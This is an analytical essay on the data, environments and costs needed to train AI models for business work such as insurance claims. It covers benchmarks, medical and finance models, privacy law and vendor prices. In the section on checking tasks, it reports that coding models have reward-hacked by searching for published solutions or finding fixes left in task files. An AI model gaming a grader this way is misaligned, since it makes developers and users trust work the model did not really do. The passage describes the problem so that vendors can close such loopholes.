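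His point about variety is still sensible. In the coding experiments, a model learned more from problems of several kinds than from the same number of one kind, and it would probably learn very little from the thousandth recording of someone choosing from a menu in Gmail. An insurer might learn more by recording a few handlers in different offices as they deal with unusual claims than by recording everybody all day. Recording only a few handlers would also expose fewer people's private messages.

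To measure how much its recordings helped, Meta would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the recordings and one without, and give both the same test. VideoAgentTrek reports a comparison of this kind, but Meta has not published one. Without it, even a large improvement in Meta's models would not show that the recordings helped.

Some people will share their work in return for a discount. Meta charges developers much less for its coding product if they let it learn from their work, and the company reports strong uptake, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

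### Whether computer use needs such recordings

Test results offer some indirect evidence. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, a model must submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to read the company's guide, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and deal with a new email that arrives while it is working. The test uses 31 specially built websites, including one for insurance claims.

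Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which determine a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the test, gives formulas for the two ways of combining the scores from N tasks:

partial score = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A model that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of 0%. The partial score measures progress better, but the binary score is closer to what an employer needs, because the missed checkpoint might be whether the payment went to the right bank account.

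The table shows selected results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Snorkel is a data company that helped with the test.

| Model | Developer | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 15.8% | 44.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.3% | 62.7% |

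Meta's binary score rose by 23 points between versions 1.2 and 1.3, and Anthropic's rose by 24 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A gain of this size therefore does not require recordings of Meta's employees, and those recordings may not explain Meta's gain. Recordings in general could still matter, because developers rarely disclose their training data and Anthropic may have obtained some elsewhere.

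The size of the gains is also uncertain. Another run of Opus 5 on the same leaderboard, at the same effort setting, had a binary score of only 31.4% and a partial score of 68.3%. Steel.dev, which tracks results from several sources, lists Meta's own figures for Muse Spark 1.3 as 32.0% and 66.9%. It warns that the June and August versions of the test differ in their tasks and grading, so some of the apparent progress may come from changes to the test. Meta's two models also ran at different effort settings.

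Other results are even harder to compare. Anthropic reported a binary score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9% for its later Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the 82 tasks that can run offline.

Models' mistakes on the test are more informative than their ranking. XLANG Lab's analysis in June found that on the long tasks, models forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Basic control of the screen was not the problem, and Opus 4.8 already completed 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Meta wanted recordings to teach its models about menus and shortcuts, which the best models from other companies had apparently mostly mastered by then.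 Meta's models may have been further behind.

Recordings might still help with the harder problems, since people at work do notice new emails and check their sums. But a log of clicks and keystrokes shows this only indirectly. If a handler reopens an invoice just before paying it, a model can't easily tell whether she was checking the date, the total or the plumber's address. A narrated recording would make this clearer but cost more to produce.

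Giving the models more compute while they worked did little to make up for a lack of these skills. GPT-5.5 had a binary score of 13% whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, but its completion rate was 7.6 percentage points higher.

OSWorld 2.0 is weaker evidence about knowledge that exists only inside a firm. XLANG Lab notes that companies rarely share complete workflows because these involve sensitive data and in-house software and conventions. Its annotators therefore created about 90% of the tasks by studying tutorials and documentation, trying out the software, and drawing on online discussions and their own experience. Interviews with practitioners yielded good tasks but were expensive, and few of the tasks suggested through questionnaires were usable. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic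 files and combine unrelated steps.

The test thus mostly measures whether a model can do work that a diligent outsider could reconstruct. Its results suggest that developers can teach models general computer skills without recording an entire workforce, but they don't show whether a model could guess which brokers an insurer's handlers never argue with.

### A surgical robot and the robot data gap

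Demonstrations seem harder to replace in manual work, for which the internet has no data comparable to its supply of text and software tutorials. Simulation can provide some of the practice, but living tissue is much harder to simulate than a chessboard.

*SRT-H* (2025), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, trained a surgical robot on part of a gallbladder removal. The robot had to clip and then cut a duct and an artery, which takes 17 steps. People provided about 17 hours of demonstrations by operating the robot on pig gallbladders. One part of the system uses the camera images to give instructions in words, including corrections when something goes wrong, and another part turns the instructions into movements. The robot completed the procedure on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training.

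Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so the true failure rate could still be too high for hospital use. The organs were also outside the body, where breathing did not move them and blood did not hide the duct. The robot worked more slowly than an expert surgeon and did not do the rest of the operation. Even so, the experiment shows that a machine can learn a delicate manual skill from a modest number of recordings, without anyone first putting the skill into words. The source of the skill is also much clearer than in Meta's case, because the robot learned its movements by imitating the demonstrations. It is less clear how many of the 17 hours the robot needed.

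A general-purpose robot would need far more data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robotics has a "100,000-year data gap". This is roughly how long a person would need to read the data used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute without a break, a person would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video will close the gap soon, and would rather engineers build robots useful enough to collect data as they work.

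Companies have since announced much larger collections. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported that it had collected 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data on people and robots handling objects, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years.

But Goldberg's figure is a poor estimate of how much data robots need. An hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry don't contain comparable information, and many robot models start from language and image models, so they don't have to learn from demonstrations what a towel is. The amount of data needed also depends on how varied the work is. The surgical robot performed one procedure on similar organs with the same instruments, whereas a plumber encounters different pipes in every house.

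Generalist AI also reported that its smaller models stopped improving with more data while its larger ones kept improving. If that holds for other robots, compute and demonstrations are partly complements, so a developer with only one of them will gain less from it than the price claim suggests.

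## Surveys, usage records and law on data locked inside organisations

An insurer already has years of claim files, emails and internal memos that record its employees' work, so it doesn't have to monitor staff, as Meta did, to get such data. But outside developers can't read these records. How much this limits automation depends on whether a model has to be trained on the records or only has to read a few of them while it works.

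### Training data and context

*Training data* changes the numbers inside a model, so it affects how the model handles every later task. *Context* is material that someone gives the model for one task, without changing those numbers. The insurer's memo about second signatures only has to be context, because a model that wasn't trained on the memo can still follow it if someone supplies it with the relevant task, much as a temp could.

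The usual way to supply context is *retrieval*:

1. Software splits the insurer's memos, policies and old files into passages and builds a search index, which records who may open each passage.
2. A handler asks the model to settle a claim, and the model searches the index for rules on burst pipes and large payments.
3. The index returns the best matches, leaving out anything that this handler has no permission to see.
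4. The model reads the passages along with the claim and drafts a decision.

The insurer's contract can bar the developer from training on any of this, as business contracts commonly do. The insurer can also replace the memo when the rule changes, without retraining the model.

Retrieval fails if nobody wrote the rule down, or if nothing prompts the model to search for it. It also works badly for knowledge that is spread thinly over many files, such as how to spot padded invoices. If 100,000 claim files average 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, they contain 500 million tokens, 500 times what a model with a one-million-token limit can read at once. The insurer could compute some statistics from the files in advance and give them to the model, but it would probably have to train a model on the files to capture the rest.

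### Why firms say they don't use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms about AI every year. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey covered about 157,000 firms with at least ten employees, and that 20% of firms used some form of AI. Eurostat asked about obstacles only at firms that had considered AI but did not use it. These firms made up 11.1% of all firms, according to AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025) has a fuller table for Germany in 2024. Firms could give more than one reason.

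| Reason for not using AI | EU, 2025 | Germany, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 71% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 58% |
| Data protection and privacy | 53% | 53% |
| Availability or quality of data | 43–44% (medium and large firms, estimated) | 45% |
| Cost | 38% | 28% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 18% | 21% |

The EU figure for data availability is an estimate of the share among firms that had considered AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives 6.5% for firms with 50 to 249 employees and 6.9% for larger ones, but these appear to be shares of all firms. Lack of expertise has figures on both bases, 10.5% of all medium-sized firms and 69.2% of those that had considered AI, and the ratio between them can be used to convert the other shares.

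Data is therefore a common obstacle but not the main one. More firms worry about whether they are allowed to use the data they have than about lacking data, and the share citing data protection rose from 49% to 53% in a year, while the share citing expertise hardly changed. These answers overlap, since a firm without a data engineer may not know whether its files are usable. The survey also leaves out firms that discovered their records were disorganised only after they started using AI. Nor does it distinguish between firms that wanted data to train a model and those that wanted data to give to an existing one. A firm with too few records for training may still have all the documents it would need to give a model.

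### How much context business tasks use

Usage records show what firms supply to AI models. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic sorted a million transcripts from businesses that connect its Claude models to their own software. It grouped them by task, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and calculated the average input and output length for each task. The input includes any files the business sends. Across tasks, a 1% longer input was associated with a 0.38% longer output.

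Anthropic treats output length as a rough measure of complexity and concludes that complex tasks need disproportionately more context. It suggests that access to information may limit businesses more than the model's abilities do. A sales strategy, for example, may depend on what account managers know but have never entered in a database, whereas a programmer's code is all in one place.

The regression is weak support for the word "disproportionately". It predicts output length from input length, but the claim is about how much input a given output needs. In a fit like this one, the slopes in the two directions multiply to R², the share of the variation that the line explains, which was 0.29. The original slope was 0.38, so the reverse slope is 0.29/0.38, or about 0.77. Tasks with outputs twice as long therefore had inputs only about 1.7 times as long on average, which is less than proportional.

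Customers pay for every token, so they have a reason not to send more than a task needs. This makes the usage data decent evidence that longer work uses more context. But the data doesn't show how well the tasks were done, or which tasks businesses never attempted because they couldn't assemble the information. The GDPval experiment with shortened requests is more direct evidence that missing context makes a model's work worse.

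Two later editions add indirect evidence. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points to 13% of business use between August and November 2025. These tasks include handling email and updating customer records, so some firms had evidently connected models to such material. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Those with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do less of their work than people in their first year did, by about ten percentage points. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment, awareness of context and reading a situation. These answers would make sense if experienced workers rely on a lot of unrecorded context, but people may also overrate how special their own work is.

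### A finance model that general models overtook

If context is often enough, training on private data should give a lasting advantage only in some domains. In the best-known attempt in finance, Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT (2023)* tested whether high-quality financial data would improve results on financial tasks.

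Bloomberg's model mostly outperformed general models of similar or larger size. In Bloomberg's own test of finding company names in text and linking them to the right company, it scored 64.8, and the best of three rivals scored 58.8, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities (2025)*. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics? (2023)* soon found that GPT-4 did better than Bloomberg's model on several public financial tests, including questions that require arithmetic on company reports, though not at picking out names.

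BloombergGPT took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, about a hundred times as much. That increase in compute was large enough to make up for BloombergGPT's specialised data. Most of the financial text in that data was also web pages, news and company filings that other developers could collect, and Bloomberg's own writing made up under 1% of the training text.

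### Medical records that no one else has

Epic, an American company whose software stores patients' records for hospitals, has data that is much harder to replace. Its Cosmos database combines de-identified records from 310 health systems. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used the records of 118 million patients to train models called Comet from scratch. They converted each diagnosis, prescription, test result or gap in time into one or more tokens and trained the models to predict the next token, using no ordinary text.

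To estimate a patient's risk of stroke, the model reads her history and generates many possible futures. If 6 out of 100 simulated futures contain a stroke within three years, it estimates her risk at 6%. The same simulations can estimate her chance of being admitted to hospital, so nobody has to train a separate model for each question.

Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models that the team had trained for each task separately, and larger versions of Comet did better. It matched or beat the single-task models on six of ten outcomes for patients with high blood pressure, but did worse on every diagnosis tested for patients with high cholesterol. The results show that one general medical model can replace many narrow ones. But all the models were trained on Epic's data, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a developer could do without it.

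What such a model can predict depends heavily on how the records are prepared. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 4.3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, trained with 2.2 times the compute and on new kinds of data, such as blood pressure readings and explicit records of death. Its errors in predicting laboratory values were 18–46% smaller. It could also predict mortality, which the earlier model could not do because its data had no token for death. In different groups of adults, it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who did not 82–94% of the time. However, deaths at home may be missing from the records, and the team, most of whom work for Epic, note that hospitals still need to check the model on their own patients and test whether it is useful in practice.

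The new model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of BloombergGPT's compute, so many companies could afford to train it if they had the records. Its data differ from BloombergGPT's in two ways. Patients' histories are not on the web, so a general model can't have been trained on a close substitute. The records also link outcomes to each patient's earlier history, whereas most of Bloomberg's text describes things that other people also wrote about.

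The advantage of training on Epic's data may still be smaller than it looks, because general models were trained on a great deal of medical research, which reports how often many treatments fail and diseases progress. Researchers could measure what Epic's data adds by giving a frontier model each new patient's record as context and comparing its predictions with those of the model trained on Epic's data. If the frontier model did as well, hospitals would only need to supply records as context, not for training.

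### What the law allows

US and EU law also treats the two uses differently. The table gives the general rules in late 2026, leaving out many exceptions.

| | Developer runs a model for the organisation | Developer trains its own general model |
|---|---|---|
| US health records (HIPAA, the health privacy law) | Allowed for treatment, payment and running the organisation, under a contract that protects the records | Usually needs each patient's authorisation or de-identified records |
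| US bank and insurance records (Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act) | Allowed for service providers, under a contract that limits what they do with the data | Usually requires telling customers and letting them opt out |
| EU personal data (GDPR) | Allowed if the organisation has a legal basis and the developer acts only on its instructions | Developer needs its own legal basis, and further conditions apply to health data |

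A hospital can let a model read a patient's notes without letting the developer keep them. Much of the fear that firms report in surveys is about a use that the law permits under the right contract, though firms still have to negotiate that contract and control who can see which data.

The EU rules on training are less settled. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a developer's "legitimate interest" can sometimes justify training on personal data without consent. It also warned that a trained model may count as personal data if people can extract personal details from it. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that records with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The European Commission then proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR and stating explicitly that AI training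 can be a legitimate interest. That proposal is separate from the July 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

A new EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, will also let approved researchers and companies train algorithms on the health records of patients who have not opted out, inside secure computing facilities. Most of these provisions apply only from March 2029. This is a clear example of the delay claim, because more compute won't bring that date forward.

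### Taking the names out

Both legal systems make it easier to share records that no longer identify anyone. To de-identify records under HIPAA, a hospital can either delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates except the year, or have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. A model like Epic's has to learn how much time passes between events, so it needs more than the year. An expert might allow a hospital to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals.

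Neither method guarantees anonymity. The first lets a hospital keep a patient's sex, year of birth and the first three digits of the postcode, provided that more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. In an area of 20,000 people, only about 110 share a given sex and year of birth. If a neighbour also knows that the patient has a condition affecting 1% of people, only about one of those 110 would match. Payment records carry a similar risk. In 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the 1.1 million people in a set of card records covering three months, even though the records contained no names.

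Even when four purchases single out one person in a database, identifying that person requires access to the records and knowledge of those purchases. Controlled access therefore protects people better than deleting names and publishing the rest. US rules on data sales to countries such as China reflect this by restricting, since April 2025, bulk transfers of Americans' health and financial data even when it is de-identified.

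### Sending the model to the data

*Federated learning* avoids moving the records at all. A central server sends a model to every hospital, each hospital trains it on its own patients, and only the changed model goes back. The server combines the results and starts another round. With the simplest method, the new model is the average

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ are the numbers inside hospital k's model, nₖ is how many patients it used, and n is the total.

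The method can work. In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues trained a model across 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On a standard measure of accuracy, it did 16% better on average than models that were each trained at a single institution.

Federated learning only partly keeps the data private. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who sees the model updates computed from a small batch of examples can sometimes reconstruct the examples. Hospitals can encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, or add random noise, although noise tends to make the model less accurate. Each hospital still needs a legal basis for using its patients' records to train a model. Somebody also has to make the records comparable before training. Epic had a head start because its hospitals all use its software.

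### Buying what the law doesn't lock up

Developers can also ask workers for examples of their work. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that recruits workers to produce training data, had asked contractors to upload real work from current or past jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays that contractors had to provide the original request, such as a manager's instruction, together with the finished file, and that OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days. OpenAI wanted the tasks to measure its models and, according to Wired, also to train them.

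A request paired with a finished file makes a good task with a reference answer, but it doesn't show how the person produced the file. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal details before uploading files and offered a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Lawyers doubted that contractors could judge what was confidential, and warned that the tool might miss details embedded in code or tables. The contractor's former employer may also own the file. Even perfect cleaning removes much of what makes private data valuable. A claims handler who uploads an old settlement would have to delete the insurer's unpublished payment rules, so the model would learn how handlers write up settlements but not when this insurer requires a second signature.

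Buying data directly from a company avoids the question of whether a former employee may share it. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that data vendors spend heavily on companies' code repositories, which record bugs and the changes that fixed them. These repositories supply an environment and a grader as well as data, because a vendor can give a model the code as it was before a fix and test whether it finds the bug.

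Vendors also buy archives of email and workplace chat. These could fill some of the gaps that finished files leave, because they may show a handler asking a colleague about a suspicious invoice and getting an answer. But they rarely show who was right as clearly as a bug fix does. They also contain messages from customers and staff who never agreed to the sale, and a company that sells its own rights in an archive can't waive those people's privacy rights.

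Once a vendor has turned such material into a product, it can sell that product to more buyers at almost no extra cost. ChinaTalk reports that American developers may pay four or five times as much to be the only buyer, and that even then the vendor's experience of building the product helps it make similar ones for competitors. Buying private data in this way may therefore give a developer only a temporary advantage. Epic shares its data only with the health systems that contribute to it.

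## Prices and interviews on what a new domain costs

After a developer buys an insurer's old files, someone has to copy the claims software, turn the files into tasks and write a grader for each task before a model can be trained on the work itself. An industry of start-ups now sells this service, mostly under confidential contracts. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about it for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, including staff from companies that build these training environments, leading AI developers and newer laboratories.

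| What a developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat app Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software-engineering task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the normal price |

Several interviewees agreed on the range for ordinary tasks, and two founders independently gave the premium for exclusive rights. The $300,000 figure has weaker support because it comes from one person. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives the price of a simple website copy and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Developers pay for a copy once and reuse it for later models.

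One copy of a business application can support hundreds of tasks, so its price is spread across them. At 500 tasks per copy, a $300,000 copy adds $600 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 copy adds $40.

### Why checking is harder than hiring

A task about burst pipes needs someone who knows about them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't very hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. Interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the quality that matters. Coding models, for example, have searched for a published solution or found the fix in later versions of the project that the task's author had left in the files. In a copied claims system, the original settlement might still be in the payments table, where a model could look it up without reading the policy.

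The author of a task can't foresee all such shortcuts. The vendor has to let a strong model attempt the task, read the high-scoring attempts, close any loopholes the model used and try again. Interviewees said this takes many rounds. The checking also takes expert time, because the reader has to tell an unusual but correct settlement from a cheat. Contractors may also hand their work to a language model, in which case the developer pays for expertise it doesn't get. Hiring more contractors creates more work to check, and one researcher said that people who can oversee the process are hard to find.

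A typical price of $1,000 per task pays for only about seven hours of expert work, which has to cover writing the task, solving it, testing the grader and having a second person review everything. This rough estimate uses figures for Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data. Mercor pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor puts their average pay at just over $95 an hour.

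The difficulty also has to suit the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, so that it has some success to learn from. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a careful vendor has another expert solve it without seeing the answer.

Tasks can also become too easy. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A developer can therefore use its copy of the claims software for years but has to keep buying harder claims for the model to process.

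The sample is small and anonymous, and half of the interviewees answered only in writing. Vendors also gain from the belief that good tasks are scarce, since it helps justify their prices. But their customers made similar complaints. One lab researcher said many copied websites are so buggy they are useless.

Mercor's statements show why a vendor's view should be treated with some caution. Its website says that the bottleneck in automation is human expertise, which Mercor sells. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that copies business software. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, then wrote that the constraint had shifted to environments. Mercor also said that Deeptune's team had copied hundreds of applications in two years. If so, copying software can't be the slowest part of the work,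 though the number of copies doesn't show how good they are.

### The compute that one task uses

The price of a task is only part of what a developer spends on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the rest. They assumed 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model:

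64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in one training run costs $480. Developers use tasks repeatedly, in experiments as well as in final training, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. These figures assume a rollout length forecast for 2026. The estimate of typical length in August 2025 was around 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run and $480 for five.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay much more for tasks. They argue that data and compute are complements, so it makes little sense to spend $2,400 of compute on a poor task that cost $100. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their company, Mechanize, builds and sells environments, so it would benefit if customers agreed. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard several months later were still below the prediction.

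The argument is sound, but it depends on the actual cost of compute. Suppose a third of the $100 tasks and 5% of the $600 tasks are useless, and the developer discovers this only after using compute on them. The table shows the total cost per usable task.

| Compute spent on each task | Using $100 tasks | Using $600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $3,750 | $3,160 |
| $360 | $690 | $1,010 |

The more expensive tasks are the better buy if rollouts cost $2,400, but the cheap ones are better if rollouts cost $360. The lower figure is plausible because the higher one is based on a selling price of $15 per million tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. If xAI had a similar margin on Grok 4, running $2,400 worth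 of rollouts would cost it about $360.

The selling price is still the right measure for a developer that has more customers than chips, because each rollout takes the place of a sale. Anthropic says it is in that position. The estimate also leaves out the computation that updates the model after each batch. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in this kind of training, so including the updates could raise the estimate by up to about 40%. Besides wasting compute, flawed tasks can teach a model to exploit a bad grader. The developer may then have to throw away the training run, which strengthens the case for paying more.

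### An illustrative budget for home insurance claims

The table estimates what a developer would pay for 500 tasks and one copy of the claims software to train a model on home insurance claims. The middle column uses $1,000 per task and the price of a complex copy, and the other columns use the ends of the reported ranges. The figures are illustrative because no vendor has published a price for this domain.

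| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Copy of the software | $20,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total for tasks and software | $120,000 | $800,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Compute, at $2,400 per task | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

In the middle case, the developer spends $2 million, of which $800,000 (40%) goes on tasks and software. If compute is instead valued at $360 per task, it costs $180,000, and the tasks and software cost more than four times as much. Exclusive rights could raise the cost of tasks and software to between $3.2 million and $4 million.

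The number of tasks is the weakest assumption. Ritchie and colleagues improved a large model with only 363 tasks in an experiment with office work, so 500 could be enough to make a difference, but it might be far too few to make a model reliable. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks to train one of its models, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $1,000 each, these would have cost about $25 million.

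DeepSeek didn't have to pay that much, because it extracted the tasks from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe a similar public project, SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed changes to software projects and kept those that came with tests which failed before the change and passed after it. Further automatic checks left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original total. This low yield hardly matters, because the proposed changes are free and a computer sorts them. An insurer's closed files have no equivalent of these tests, so people have to create the graders. Automatic methods such as EnvFactory's can make the software copy much cheaper, but in the middle case that is the smaller part of the cost.

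A model that has learned claims handling in general still has to learn how each insurer does it. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, distinguishes these two kinds of knowledge and says that an agent that lacks either fails in practice. Mercor therefore builds a separate test for each business customer, based on that company's own work. Some company rules, such as when a payment needs a second signature, can go into the model's context. Rules that need training would add a cost for every insurer, on top of the $2 million for the domain.

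### How much developers spend on data

Mercor's accounts give some idea of the size of this market. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth* (2026) cites a post in which Foody put it at $3 billion by November, with $250 million of sales in the latest month. These figures include what Mercor pays its experts. The company put those payments at $4 million a day in the summer, enough for about 42,000 hours of work at $95 an hour.

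On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced $750 million of funding at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Some of the funding bought shares from employees, so not all of it is new money for building environments. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that the company hasn't disclosed how much went to those purchases.

American vendors also sell to China. The six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with them, according to industry sources in a Forbes investigation summarised by Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. That figure covers data services in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has given a separate one for environments. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly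 gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. Chinese laboratories have also reportedly avoided paying for bad products by buying the same ones as OpenAI and Anthropic, which they knew had already proved useful.

Developers spend far more on compute than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, and a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, that would be about 8% of a year's spending on such compute at that pace.

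The Chinese share looks smaller still. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The $500 million paid to American vendors is about 0.4% of that. The comparison is loose because the two groups of companies don't match exactly, the data centres will also serve customers for years, and Chinese laboratories can get data from other suppliers.

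All these shares are far below the 40% in the illustrative budget, partly because developers use most of their research compute for other things, such as training on ordinary text and running experiments. They also make many tasks themselves, and vendors' revenue doesn't include those costs. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house.

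### Why a small expense can still hold up training

Data can limit training even when developers spend little on it. Suppose the insurance developer doubles its spending on compute from $1.2 million to $2.4 million without buying more claims. The extra rollouts repeat the same 500 claims, and as the model gets better at them, it learns less from each attempt. If the vendor takes three months to write and check another 500, the developer must wait that long to make good use of the extra compute, even though the claims cost less than the compute. Spending on data may even stay low because vendors can't deliver more good tasks. One founder said that difficulty producing more tasks at the required quality kept the company's revenue from growing.

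Prices offer some evidence against a severe shortage. Most tasks sold for $2,000 or less. A developer with billions of dollars for compute could easily pay ten times that, and if good tasks were very scarce, one would expect rival developers to bid up the price. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which is modest for a company whose product its customers can't do without. Its annualised revenue also grew from $2 billion to $3 billion within about five months, which suggests that vendors can expand quickly.

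But prices may be a poor guide here. Buyers often can't tell a sound task from a hackable one until a model has trained on it, so they have little reason to pay a new vendor extra for a promise of quality. Revenue measures how much vendors sell, not how much of it is useful. Overall, the evidence fits a delay of some months for each new domain better than a lasting shortage that money can't fix. Developers can also prepare many domains at once if they can find enough people to check the work.

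### When a custom system pays for itself

A large developer can afford to cover some domains that are not worth the cost to the firm that needs them. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, compares the cost of building and running a computer vision system with the wages it would save. At the time, a developer usually had to train such a system on labelled images for each task.

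In an example from Svanberg and colleagues, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend about 6% of their time checking food quality by eye. A perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The researchers estimated that, across the American economy, firms could profitably automate only 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by wages. For the rest, a single firm had too little of the task to justify the cost, even if the technology worked.

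The same reasoning applies to the $2 million for insurance claims. Suppose a handler costs $60,000 a year and the model saves a fifth of her time, worth $12,000. An insurer with 20 handlers would save $240,000 a year and need more than eight years to recover the $2 million, before counting the cost of running the model. A developer whose customers employ 10,000 handlers could recover it in about two months, even if it kept only a tenth of the savings. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation becomes much more attractive when one system serves many firms. General-purpose models have made it easier to share systems this way, so 23% is probably too low an estimate of what is profitable to automate today. The estimate is still useful for tasks that only a few firms do, or that each firm does in its own way.

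### What AlphaFold's training data cost

In some domains, the data cost far more than the compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have added to since 1971. Kourabi and Patel put the number of samples at 170,000. The archive's managers have estimated that repeating the experiments behind an average entry would cost about $100,000, so replacing those samples would cost about $17 billion. The final training of AlphaFold 2 took 128 cores of Google's AI chips about eleven days, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars at public cloud prices. DeepMind spent far more than that on staff and failed experiments, but still far less than $17 billion.

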